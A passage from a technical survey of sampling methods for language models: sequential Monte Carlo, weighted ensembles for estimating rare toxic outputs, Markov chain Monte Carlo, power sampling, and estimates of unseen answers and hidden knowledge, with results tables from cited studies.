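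The automaton shows whether a text can still be finished, but not how likely the model is to finish it. To estimate that likelihood, Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model that also moves between states, on 2 million texts sampled from the language model. Combining it with the automaton gives another hidden Markov model, small enough for a program to add up the probabilities of all valid endings. This sum only approximates the language model's own lookahead probability, but importance weights correct for the difference.

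They tested the proposals on 500 database questions with Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the percentage of queries that gave the right result. The last column gives the time per token on function calls, relative to unconstrained writing.

| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 59.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 | 1.08 |
| Automaton with token limit | 59.0 | 66.8 | 69.0 | 1.10 |
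| Automaton and hidden Markov model | 56.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 3.11 |

With the hidden Markov model, four particles did slightly better than eight masked ones. However, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the differences between proposals may be partly chance. With one particle, the hidden Markov model did worst because nothing corrected its errors. With eight particles, the automaton alone did just as well and took almost no extra time.

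Using fewer particles doesn't always save time. On function calls, four particles with the largest hidden Markov model were right 70.5% of the time, and sixteen masked particles were right 69.7% of the time. But that model makes each token take 10.2 times as long as it does in unconstrained writing. If time grows in proportion to the number of particles, the four take more than twice as long as the sixteen.

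Still, the proposal can matter far more than the number of particles. Xefteri and colleagues had GPT-2 write sentences with a prescribed grammatical structure and scored the match from 0 to 100. A single ordinary draw scored 12.31 on average, and 20 particles drawn from the model scored 28.26. With a proposal that also used a simple table of which words fit each part of speech, 6 particles scored about 93, and adding more hardly helped. However, the table restricted the vocabulary, so the sentences were less varied.

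When a program returns only one text, the compute spent on writing the others is worthwhile only if it improves that text. In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) ran sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using about ten times the compute of greedy decoding. This raised the score for finding names in news text from 0.434 to 0.578, but a beam search of width 3 reached 0.586 with about a third as much compute as sequential Monte Carlo. When the model translated English into the written labels used for sign language, the score fell from 0.339 to 0.236. The program returned its most probable text, and the target distribution included handmade checks on faithfulness to the source. The scores therefore measure how useful that target was for the task, not how closely the particles followed it.

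### Weighted ensembles

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that physicists have used since 1996 to simulate how proteins bind. The adapted version estimates how often a model produces a rare kind of text, without a special proposal or a lookahead estimate.

The program starts N particles, or unfinished texts, with a weight of 1/N each, and the model extends them using its unaltered probabilities. At set checkpoints, the program sorts the particles into bins and draws about the same number from each occupied bin, in proportion to their weights. It then divides each bin's total weight equally among the particles drawn from it. Crowded bins lose particles and sparse bins gain copies, but each bin's total weight stays the same. The estimated probability of the rare event is the total weight of the finished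 texts in which it occurs.

Suppose four particles from the toy model begin with A, A, A and B, and are binned by first token. The three A particles become two, each with weight 0.375, and the single B particle becomes two, each with weight 0.125. There are now two chances to generate z after B, and each success counts half as much as before.

The estimate is unbiased however the program chooses the bins because, as in sequential Monte Carlo, the weights of a particle's copies add up, on average, to its original weight. Bad bins only make the estimate noisier. Because the weights of all the particles always add up to 1, picking one finished text with probability equal to its weight gives an exact sample from the output distribution. Sequential Monte Carlo can't guarantee an exact sample from its target.

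The benefit is greatest when a rare text has to start with an unusual opening. Suppose one text in a thousand opens in a certain way, and 1% of those become toxic, so the overall probability is 0.00001. If one of 1,000 particles has this opening and there are two bins, the program makes 500 copies of it, each with a weight of 0.000002. About five of them should become toxic, adding up to the correct 0.00001. A thousand direct draws would produce 0.01 toxic texts on average. But copying cannot create an opening that no particle has, which happens in 37% of runs.

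Weighted ensembles and sequential Monte Carlo have to pause while generating a text and continue it several times from the same point. This is easy with a downloaded model, but not with one like Claude Fable 5.2, which doesn't let developers write the beginning of a reply.

### A test on toxic stories

Liu and colleagues used the same small story-writing model as Zhao and colleagues, with a prompt about a girl who finds a huge cabinet in her living room. They estimated the probability of a toxic continuation as 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ from 1,048,576 direct draws. They then gave each method 14,336 samples per run and reported results over 40 runs. Direct sampling would produce an average of 0.18 toxic stories per run.

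They compared several ways to form the bins. A toxicity classifier can score an unfinished story, but the first few words seldom show how toxic the story will become. The best version therefore grouped stories by the language model's internal representations at first and switched to the classifier's score later. In the table, the gain is the number of direct draws needed to match the precision of one weighted-ensemble sample, and the estimates are in units of 10⁻⁵.

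| Bins | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with an estimate of zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal representations, then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Score alone | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |

Poor bins therefore made the method worse than direct sampling. With bins based on the score alone, 97.3% of the finished stories were toxic, yet the gain was only 0.38. Most of those stories presumably continued copies of the same few early openings, so they added little independent information. The random bins had the largest effective sample size, 4,085 compared with about 750 for the others, but gave the least precise estimates.

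Even the best version's estimates had a standard deviation of about 1.6 times the probability itself. Measuring the probability to within 10% would take about 3.7 million samples, compared with 8.1 million direct draws. The gain of 2.16 may also be somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the best of several internal representations tried. Two others had gains of 2.02 and 1.01.

With the same budget, the standard deviations were 4.31 for the twist functions of Zhao and colleagues and 3.72 for the altered model copies of Angell and colleagues. By the same calculation, their gains would be about 0.5 and 0.6, so neither beat direct sampling on this prompt.

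Liu and colleagues also compare the average estimates with the reference value and report errors of 1% to 4% for the versions that use internal representations. These small errors are weak evidence of accuracy, because the reference value is based on only about 13 toxic stories and has a standard error of 28%.

### When the definition of the event changes

If safety researchers revise their definition of a harmful text after collecting weighted-ensemble samples, they can still use those samples, because all the tokens come from the original model and the weights don't depend on the definition. The program only has to add up the weights of the texts that meet the new definition.

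Liu and colleagues tested this with a different prompt, about a rhinoceros. They ran each method with a strict definition of toxicity, then reused the same samples while loosening the definition in three steps, which raised the reference probability from 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. At the loosest definition, the twist method underestimated the probability by 60.9% and the altered copies by 58.1%. Weighted ensembles were off by 14.1% with the score alone and by 1.2% to 2.1% with internal representations. The reference for the loosest definition is based on about 300 toxic stories and is accurate to about 6%, which is enough to confirm the large errors but not to rank the small ones.

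Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to poor coverage. An ideal proposal for the strict definition never produces the milder texts that the loose definition adds. Real proposals usually give those texts a small probability, but a typical run still misses most of them and its estimate is too low, as happened with the importance sampler that hardly ever drew Bz.

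## Markov chain Monte Carlo: revising a text until it follows the target distribution

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from a finished text, whereas sequential Monte Carlo corrects a set of texts while the model is still writing them. At each step, the method proposes a change to the text and accepts or rejects it by a random test. The resulting texts form a Markov chain, which means each text depends only on the one before it. With the right test, the probability that the chain is at a given text approaches that text's target probability as the number of steps grows.

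### The Metropolis–Hastings rule

The usual test is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published in 1953 and W. K. Hastings generalised in 1970. Write x for the current text, y for the proposed one, q(y | x) for the probability of proposing y from x, and s for the target before rescaling, as in rejection sampling. The program accepts y with probability

$$A(x \to y) = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{s(y)\, q(x \mid y)}{s(x)\, q(y \mid x)}\right\}.$$

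If it rejects y, it keeps x, which then counts as the next text in the chain.

The target probabilities are s(y)/Z and s(x)/Z, but Z cancels in the ratio, so the program only has to compare two texts it already has. It also doesn't need the bound M that rejection sampling requires.

Suppose that each step in the toy model proposes a fresh masked text, which is Az with probability 0.6 and Bz with probability 0.4. These proposals ignore the current text, so the ratio in the rule is simply the ratio of the importance weights, 0.05 for Az and 0.20 for Bz. A chain at Az accepts every proposed Bz and therefore moves there with probability 0.4. A chain at Bz accepts a proposed Az only a quarter of the time, so it moves back with probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If the chain starts from a masked text, the probability of Az falls as follows:

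| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Az | 0.600 | 0.420 | 0.339 | 0.303 | 0.279 | 0.273 | 0.273 |

Once the chain has reached the target, it stays there. It moves from Az to Bz with overall probability 0.273 × 0.40 = 0.109, and from Bz to Az with probability 0.727 × 0.15 = 0.109, so the two flows cancel. This property is called detailed balance. The rule guarantees it for every pair of texts, because

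$$s(x)\, q(y \mid x)\, A(x \to y) = \min\{s(x)\, q(y \mid x),\; s(y)\, q(x \mid y)\},$$

which stays the same if x and y trade places.

A chain that satisfies detailed balance converges to the target distribution only if it can also reach every permitted text from every other one and doesn't cycle through texts at fixed intervals.

### Burn-in, mixing and correlated samples

The first texts in a chain depend on where it started, so users normally discard them, which is called burn-in. How many to discard depends on how fast the chain mixes, meaning how quickly the starting point stops affecting the texts. In the toy model, each step shrinks the gap between the chain's distribution and the target to 45% of its previous size.

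For a real grammar, the general guarantee is much weaker. If every proposal is a fresh masked text, the total variation distance from the target after k steps is at most (1 − Z)ᵏ. With Z = 0.004, roughly the value for the SQLite test files, that bound is still 0.96 after ten steps. In practice, the chain may get much closer to the target than the bound guarantees.

Neighbouring texts in a chain are also correlated, and often identical. In the toy model, a thousand steps give an estimate of the share of Az about as precise as one from 380 independent samples from the target. Rejection sampling would turn a thousand masked draws into 550 exact samples. The repeats that come from rejected proposals are part of the correction, and deleting them would make the share of Az settle at 0.405 instead of 0.273.

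The chain is less efficient when fresh proposals are already good, but its proposals can keep most of the current text. An importance weight for a 500-token text multiplies 500 ratios, while a chain that rewrites only the last 20 tokens involves far fewer. Averages over a chain are consistent but generally biased, because a finite run still depends somewhat on its starting point.

### Editing one word at a time

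The smallest useful change is a single word. *CGMH* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) uses such changes to write sentences that contain given keywords, which is awkward for a model that writes from left to right. The program starts from the keywords alone. At each step it picks a position and, with equal probability, replaces the word there, deletes it or inserts a new one. One of its paraphrasing chains turned "what movie do you like most" into "which movie do you think is the best" in six edits.

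The program always accepted replacements, because it draws each new word with probability proportional to the target distribution. In the paraphrasing tests, it accepted 8% to 11% of insertions and 3% to 5% of deletions. It took about 150 steps to produce a fluent sentence from keywords. Volunteers rated fluency from 0 to 1 and gave its sentences with four keywords an average of 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a beam search adapted to keywords. However, the program returned the sentence with the lowest perplexity after 100 steps, so the ratings show that the chain is a good search method but not that it samples faithfully.

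A chain that changes one token at a time can't move between two permitted texts if every path between them passes through a forbidden one. Suppose a constraint on the toy model allows only Aw and Bz. Changing one token of Aw can give Bw or Az, but both are forbidden, so the chain would stay at its starting text forever.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Language Generation via Combinatorial Constraint Satisfaction*, give a less artificial example, turning "Paris is located in France" into the question "Which country is Paris located in?" Deleting "is" makes the sentence ungrammatical and breaks more of the constraints, so the probability of accepting that deletion was 5.93 × 10⁻¹². On average, the chain would need about 170 billion such proposals to accept one.

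Their method changes three words in one step. A tree search lists every combination of edits and word types at the chosen positions and favours those that satisfy the most constraints. A language model then fills in the words. For questions with required keywords, 92.67% of the outputs satisfied every constraint, compared with 18.33% for one-word edits with three times as many steps. For commands, which have a simpler form, the figures were 97.75% and 91.32%. This program, too, returned the best-scoring sentence from each run.

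### Following the gradient

Gradient-based samplers offer another way to find better proposals. A language model represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers), and the sampler calculates how small changes to these vectors would affect the text's probability. It then moves all the vectors slightly towards higher probability, adds random noise, and converts the result back into words.

*Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024) shows that three such samplers, COLD, MuCoLa and SVS, generally converge to the wrong distribution. Suppose "water" and "beer" are equally probable, but "beer" has close neighbours such as "booze" and "hooch". COLD is equally likely to land near either word, but a point near "beer" may be rounded to one of its neighbours, so "beer" comes up too rarely. MuCoLa's steps depend only on the gradient at each word,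 not the probability itself. Many distributions share the same gradients, so MuCoLa can be right for at most one of them. SVS was designed to avoid such errors, but it leaves out scaling factors that are infeasible to compute.

The Metropolis–Hastings rule can't correct these samplers in practice because it requires the probability of each proposal, which here is an intractable integral. Du and colleagues instead choose each new word directly, with a probability that depends on the gradient and on the distance from the old word. Their program can compute this probability, so it can apply the rule.

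The corrected samplers were tested on generating restaurant reviews about a given type of food. A separate classifier labeled 99% of the best sampler's reviews as on topic, compared with 92% for SVS and 58% for MuCoLa. The best sampler's reviews were also more fluent, with a perplexity of 5.2, compared with 13.9 for SVS and 33.1 for MuCoLa (lower is better).

Du and colleagues' check that their samplers are faithful to GPT-2's distribution is weaker than they suggest. With texts of 20 tokens, the average log-probability of the corrected chains quickly reached that of ancestral samples, while MuCoLa's did not. A chain stuck at a single text with that log-probability would give the same average, although Du and colleagues state that only an exact match with the target does. The test can expose a bad sampler, as it did with MuCoLa, but the claim that the corrected chains are faithful depends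 on the proof. The corrected chains also keep the number of tokens fixed, so they can't sample texts of different lengths.

### Cutting a text and regenerating the rest

Language models are best at continuing a text, so the simplest way to propose a revision is to cut the current text at some point, keep the opening and have the model write a new ending. With token masking, every proposal satisfies the constraint.

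Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues compared three ways to choose where to cut the text. Uniform gives every position the same chance, Priority chooses positions where the model is uncertain about the next token more often, and Restart always discards the whole text, as in the toy example. They prove that the distance from the target distribution never increases between steps, and that it approaches zero as long as the program sometimes discards the whole text.

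They ran ten steps with Llama-3.1-8B on the 36 tasks that Park and colleagues had used to test ASAp. On average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence was lower than with masking by a factor of 2.11 for Uniform, 2.42 for Priority and 5.07 for Restart. These factors are rough because the researchers estimated the divergence from 100 texts per method and only up to an unknown constant.

The toy model suggests why Restart, the variant that keeps nothing, did best. With Uniform, the program cuts before the first or the second token with equal probability, so half of its steps only replace z with z. The probability of Az falls from 0.60 to 0.51 after one step and 0.44 after two, compared with 0.42 and 0.339 for Restart. Masking often goes wrong early in a text, and Uniform seldom revisits the beginning. In a text of 100 tokens, ten uniform cuts have only about a 10% chance of changing the first token.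 Restart's lead is smaller for the same amount of computation, because it writes about twice as many tokens per step.

The researchers also used the chains to generate SQLite and XML test files. For each method, they gave a testing program 100 valid files as starting points, let it create variations for an hour, and measured what share of the code's branches it exercised. The table shows the averages over five runs, with ten steps per chain.

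| Source of the starting files | SQL branch coverage | XML branch coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar alone, no language model | 25.04% | 8.49% |
| Masking | 28.26% | 10.67% |
| Restart | 32.36% | 12.00% |
| Uniform | 32.93% | 12.16% |
| Priority | 33.70% | 12.81% |

All three chains covered more branches than masking, but the closer a chain came to the target distribution, the fewer branches it covered. Restart came closest, and its coverage was lower than Priority's by more than the margins of error. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that Priority explores more variants of the same file, which suits this kind of testing. Branch coverage is therefore useful for choosing a test generator but unreliable as a measure of how faithfully a method samples from the target.

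The chains also used more computation than masking. A Restart chain generates eleven files for each one it returns, or 1,100 for the whole set. That is far fewer than the roughly 25,000 that rejection sampling would need for SQLite, but the experiment doesn't show how well masking would do if 100 starting files were selected from 1,100 that it generated. The proposals used a top-p of 0.9, so the chains cannot produce some valid files, however long they run.

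### Measuring the tails of a distribution

Chains can also estimate how often a model produces extreme texts. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They asked how often its stories are very hard to read, and how often a story has an unusually high or low probability. They measured readability with a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

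Write φ(x) for the quantity of interest. The chains sample from the target

$$p_\lambda(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{-\lambda \varphi(x)},$$

which favours low values of φ if λ is positive and high values if it is negative. Each step cuts the story at a random point and lets the model write a new ending with its unaltered probabilities. For stories of a fixed length, those probabilities cancel in the Metropolis–Hastings ratio. The acceptance probability is then

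$$\min\{1,\; e^{-\lambda(\varphi(y) - \varphi(x))}\}.$$

The program therefore needs no token probabilities, only a way to continue an unfinished text, which some commercial interfaces don't offer.

Each chain ran for 40,000 steps at each of ten values of λ, from the weakest bias to the strongest. Running at a weaker bias first gives the chain a better starting point for the next value. The researchers discarded the first 10% of the texts at each value and dropped any value at which the chains still disagreed. They pooled the remaining texts with 200,000 direct draws and gave each text an importance weight to recover the model's own distribution. The weights depend on the unknown normalising constant for each λ, so the program estimates all the constants together.

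For each of the two quantities, the baseline was 4.2 million direct draws, which used about as many generated tokens as the chains, roughly 400 million. The direct draws left many parts of the tails empty or almost empty. The chains filled in those parts and produced estimates for texts orders of magnitude rarer, with much narrower relative confidence intervals. For readability, the chains reached scores well beyond any in the training data.

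The estimates remain biased because the chains had not fully settled. To gauge the bias, Dorman and colleagues repeated the calculation with only the first half of each run. Most estimates changed little, but some in the tails changed by almost their full value. They conclude that these tail estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude. The confidence intervals come from resampling about ten chains in each direction, so they don't account for any error that all the chains share.

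Strongly biased chains often got stuck in repetitive text. One story repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, which gave it an extremely difficult score on the readability formula but also made it quite probable under the model. Any new ending was likely to be more ordinary, so the chain would almost always reject it. The researchers propose running chains with different biases in parallel and letting them swap texts, so that a stuck chain can escape.

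The method also needs a quantity that changes gradually. A yes-or-no label such as "harmful" does not guide the chain toward harmful texts until it has found one. Dorman and colleagues suggest a graded substitute, such as a count of suspicious words, but the chain will find only the kinds of harm that the substitute detects.

### Sequential cost and the limits of convergence tests

Direct draws can all run at once, but each step of a chain can start only after the previous one finishes. In the experiment with children's stories, each chain ran for 400,000 steps and generated about 50 tokens per step, or 20 million tokens in sequence. At a thousand tokens per second, that would take over five hours. Running more chains in parallel reduces random error but doesn't shorten the burn-in each one needs.

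Parallel chains do make it possible to check whether they agree. Dorman and colleagues used the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which in their version is approximately

$$1 + \frac{\text{variance of the chain averages}}{\text{average variance within a chain}}.$$

The convergence statistic approaches 1 as the chains converge, and the researchers accepted values below 1.1. That is a fairly loose standard, because at 1.1 the chains' averages still vary about a third as much as values within a chain typically do.

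This kind of test can show that the chains have not converged, but it can't prove that they have. For example, the bad proposal from the discussion of importance sampling produces Az with probability 0.999 and Bz with probability 0.001. If ten chains run for 100 steps each with this proposal, there is a 36% chance that none of them reaches Bz. All ten chains then agree because they contain only Az, even though Bz has 73% of the target probability. The test uses only texts that the chains have visited, so it can't detect an important group of texts that they have all missed.

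Starting the chains from very different texts makes such a failure easier to notice. When the constraint allows only Aw and Bz, chains that all start from Aw would appear to have converged, but if some started from Bz, their results would always differ from the rest. Comparing the chain with exact samples from rejection sampling is a better test, if the acceptance rate is high enough to obtain even a few dozen.

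### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Some researchers use Markov chains to improve a model's answers rather than to show its full range. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raise the probability of each whole text to a power α greater than 1, then rescale once so that the probabilities sum to 1. The resulting target, written p^α, is a sharpened distribution over whole texts. Applying temperature token by token does not reproduce it.

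Low-temperature sampling still makes a convenient proposal. In the toy model with α = 2, 69.2% of the texts it produces start with A, compared with 51.0% under the target distribution. One Metropolis–Hastings step with fresh proposals lowers this share to 57.8%, and a second lowers it to 53.5%.

Karan and Du warn that the number of steps a chain needs can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Their program therefore writes the text in blocks. After adding each block, it repeatedly picks a random earlier position, regenerates everything from there to the end of the block, and accepts or rejects the result. To produce one 1,000-token text in blocks of 100 tokens, with ten steps per block, the program would generate about 28,500 tokens.

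They report that this method nearly matched, and sometimes beat, reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science questions, without further training of the model. Its repeated attempts also varied more than those of a model trained with reinforcement learning. But the target, p^α, is deliberately narrower than the model's output distribution. With α = 4, the share of toy-model texts that end in z falls from 11% to 0.27%. Even exact samples from p^α would therefore be a poor guide to what the model can produce, and a safety tester who used them would miss most of the rare failures.

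Several later papers try to improve the sampler. The similarly titled *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) cuts texts at decision points. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) is guided by the model's uncertainty and considers several candidates per step. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the chain with particles and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed.

Probably none of these samplers gets close to p^α. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, ran chains for 400 steps and found that they stagnated more as α grew, accepting almost only texts more probable than the current one. This happens because of the acceptance rule. If the model itself generates the proposal, a text 1,000 times less probable than the current one is accepted with probability (1/1,000)^(α−1), which is about 3% when α is 1.5 but one in a billion when α is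 4.

The particle method had a similar problem. With 64 particles, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the finished texts had only six different openings among them. A much simpler method, which keeps and copies the four most probable of 16 texts every 64 tokens, did about as well. The researchers also trained models to imitate p^α directly, and these models came closer to the target than the particle method did. The table shows the percentage of 500 mathematics problems answered correctly, with α = 4.

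| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-trained | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Particles | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Copying the most probable texts | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Training towards p^α | failed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

Many of these gaps are within the roughly two-point standard error of a 500-question test, and the table doesn't include Karan and Du's own chain. Still, most of the gain seems to come from finding probable texts, whether or not they are faithful samples from p^α. Training the base model towards p^α failed because its answers became far too short. The power α magnifies the advantage of short texts, which also made exact search return empty translations. Talwar and colleagues argue that the other samplers avoid overly short answers only because they don't converge.

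Training the instruction-trained Qwen model towards mild sharpening (α = 1.5) raised the chance of at least one correct answer in a large number of attempts, while stronger sharpening lowered it. The researchers take this as a sign that the original model could already produce some correct lines of reasoning but rarely did.

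## What a faithful sample shows about knowledge and ability

Exact samples show how often a model writes each answer to a given prompt. A sample alone doesn't show that the model doesn't know an answer it never gave, or that it can solve a problem because it solved it once. It does contain some information about answers that don't appear in it.

### Estimating the missing mass

Suppose a model answers the same question 1,000 times, and 40 of its answers occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953, divides 40 by 1,000. The result, 4%, estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next answer will be one not yet seen.

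To see why this works, set one draw aside and ask whether its answer appears among the other 999. If it doesn't, the answer occurs only once in the full sample. The share of such draws therefore estimates the chance that a draw is new after 999 others. *Forking* (2026) gives the general identity. If K₁ is the number of answers that occur once in N independent draws, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[K_1]}{N} = \sum_y p(y)\,(1-p(y))^{N-1}.$$

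The right-hand side is the expected missing mass after N − 1 draws, so the estimate is slightly too high on average for N draws. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a proof that the excess is at most 1/N. With ten draws from the toy model, the estimate averages 15.6% and the true missing mass averages 13.3%.

A single estimate can be further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also cites an error bound that holds for any distribution. For 1,000 draws at 95% confidence, the bound is 16 percentage points, which is of little use when the estimate is 4%. The typical error in this example is much smaller, at roughly one percentage point.

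The Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of unseen texts requires independent draws. In the toy model, four evenly spaced points rarely land on the same text, so the estimate averages 86%, although the unseen texts have a total probability of only 20% on average. Stochastic beam search never repeats a text, so the estimate would always be 100%. A Markov chain makes the estimate too low, because each rejected proposal repeats the current text and leaves fewer texts that occur once.

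The estimate also needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. If "Pythagorean theorem" and "theorem of Pythagoras" count as different answers, each may occur once and raise the estimate, even though they mean the same thing. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups answers by form and leaves many paraphrases separate, so it treats its missing-mass curves as upper bounds. A rule that merges different answers makes the estimate too low. For long replies compared word for word, the estimate will usually be close to 100%, which means only that the next reply will almost certainly have new wording.

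### Predicting how many answers remain

Missing mass measures the total probability of unseen answers, not how many there are. An unseen 4% could be 100 answers with a probability of 0.0004 each, or 4 million answers at one in 100 million each. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes how many new kinds a given number of further draws will reveal from how many kinds exist. Counting the kinds that exist is of little use for a model's raw texts, because the softmax gives every text some probability.

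The first question goes back to butterflies. The naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping them in Malaya in the early 1940s. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer. If Φᵢ is the number of species caught i times, and the new expedition is t times as long as the first, their estimate is

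$$\hat U = t\,\Phi_1 - t^2\,\Phi_2 + t^3\,\Phi_3 - \dots$$

For two more years, t is 1 and the estimate is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on, or 75 new species. The formula fails for longer expeditions. Corbet caught six species 15 times each, so at t = 2 those six alone add 6 × 2¹⁵ = 196,608 to the estimate.

Smoothed versions shrink the later terms. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016) prove in *Estimating the number of unseen species* that such estimators work for any distribution as long as t is at most roughly the logarithm of the sample size, and that no estimator can go substantially further for every distribution. According to Eriksson, longer predictions need an extra assumption, for example that rare kinds follow a power law.

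### How many theorems does a model know?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a smoothed estimator to estimate how many mathematical theorems a model can name. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 theorems, at temperature 1 and without nucleus truncation. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and counted two names as the same theorem if they led to the same page. They then estimated how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many answers. The table shows the results for six of the models.

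| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but its estimated total was lower. Li and colleagues regard the ranking by estimated total as more plausible, because GPT-4o had more training data. However, the same method gives an estimate of 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1,331 for a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. The estimates are better read as the number of theorem names that this prompt would eventually produce. A model that keeps listing the same famous theorems will get a low estimate even if its knowledge of mathematics is broad.

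The estimates also extend much too far for the general guarantee to apply. Each model gave up to 600,000 answers, a number whose natural logarithm is about 13, but the researchers set t to 100. They accurately predicted the number of new theorems in a hidden part of the data, but tested this only up to t = 3. The 20 names in a list aren't independent, since a model asked for a list tends not to repeat itself. Eriksson's analysis allows for this by treating each list as one draw.

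In the same paper's test of biomedical question answering, the data had almost no influence on how far the estimate exceeded the observed count, because a sample in which nearly every item appears only once can't show how many more items there are. The estimator ignores items seen more than k times, and the researchers chose k from 6, 8 and 10 by testing each on held-out data. If every item occurs exactly once, the formula with k = 10 always returns 10.47 times the number of items seen. For Mistral-7B, 630 observed keywords became an estimated 6,596, which is exactly that multiple. With k = 6, the estimate would have been about 4,280.

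### Answers that a model ranks first but never writes

A model may also hold information that it practically never writes. To test this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by ranking. They collect right and wrong answers to a question, score each answer using information from the model, and calculate

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}.$$

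K depends on how one scores the answers. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability it gives to the answer, or to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. For an internal score, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's intermediate results to predict whether an answer is right. They call knowledge hidden if the internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

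One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The two right answers and four wrong ones form eight pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. The right answer had the higher probability in only three pairs, so K, the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, was 0.375. The probe ranked all eight correctly.

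The study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 draws per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe's average K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score, with a gap of 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma at the extremes. In 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 draws. Counting only the cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 0.01 lowers the figure to 7.2%.

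This doesn't contradict the sampling theory. If an answer never appears in a thousand draws, that puts its probability below about 0.003, but the network could still contain any amount of information about it.

The 9% figure is uncertain because the probe can rank a right answer first by luck. A random ranking would put the right answer first 5% of the time with 19 wrong candidates and 1% of the time with 99. The probe also learned from about 2,000 other questions of the same four types, so its rankings reflect that training as well as the model's own information.

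The probe was of limited help in practice. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of questions correctly, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 draws raised this to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. Most of the possible gain was therefore unavailable because the model hadn't generated the right answer.

### Supplying the first token

A model might complete the right answer 90% of the time when given its first token, but write that first token only 0.1% of the time. A thousand draws would then have a 41% chance of missing the answer.

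*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens by giving 16 open models the first token of the right answer and letting them continue. The tests used three sets of English trivia questions, and the main results exclude one-token answers. The first token corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. The share was between 40% and 50% for all but the three least accurate models, including for those with 70 and 72 billion parameters. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model.

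However, the first token is also a clue. If the question asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, a model given "P" as the start of the answer could guess Paris. The researchers therefore paired questions of the same type, such as two about cities, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and, separately, with that of its partner's answer. They chose pairs in which the model assigned the two tokens about equal probability. Four models continued the right token more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, against 50% by chance. This shows that the models have some information about which start is right, but the effect is modest, and much of the correction may still come from the clue.

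Sampling with written-out reasoning reached many of the same answers without the first token as a clue. For Llama-3.1-8B, at least one of 16 such attempts was right for 77% of the errors that the first token had corrected, and for 59% of all errors. But when the researchers tried 36 possible first characters and used the model's own scores to choose among the results, accuracy rose only about as much as with beam search, because the model usually scored its own wrong start higher than the right one.

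### Every sample depends on its prompt

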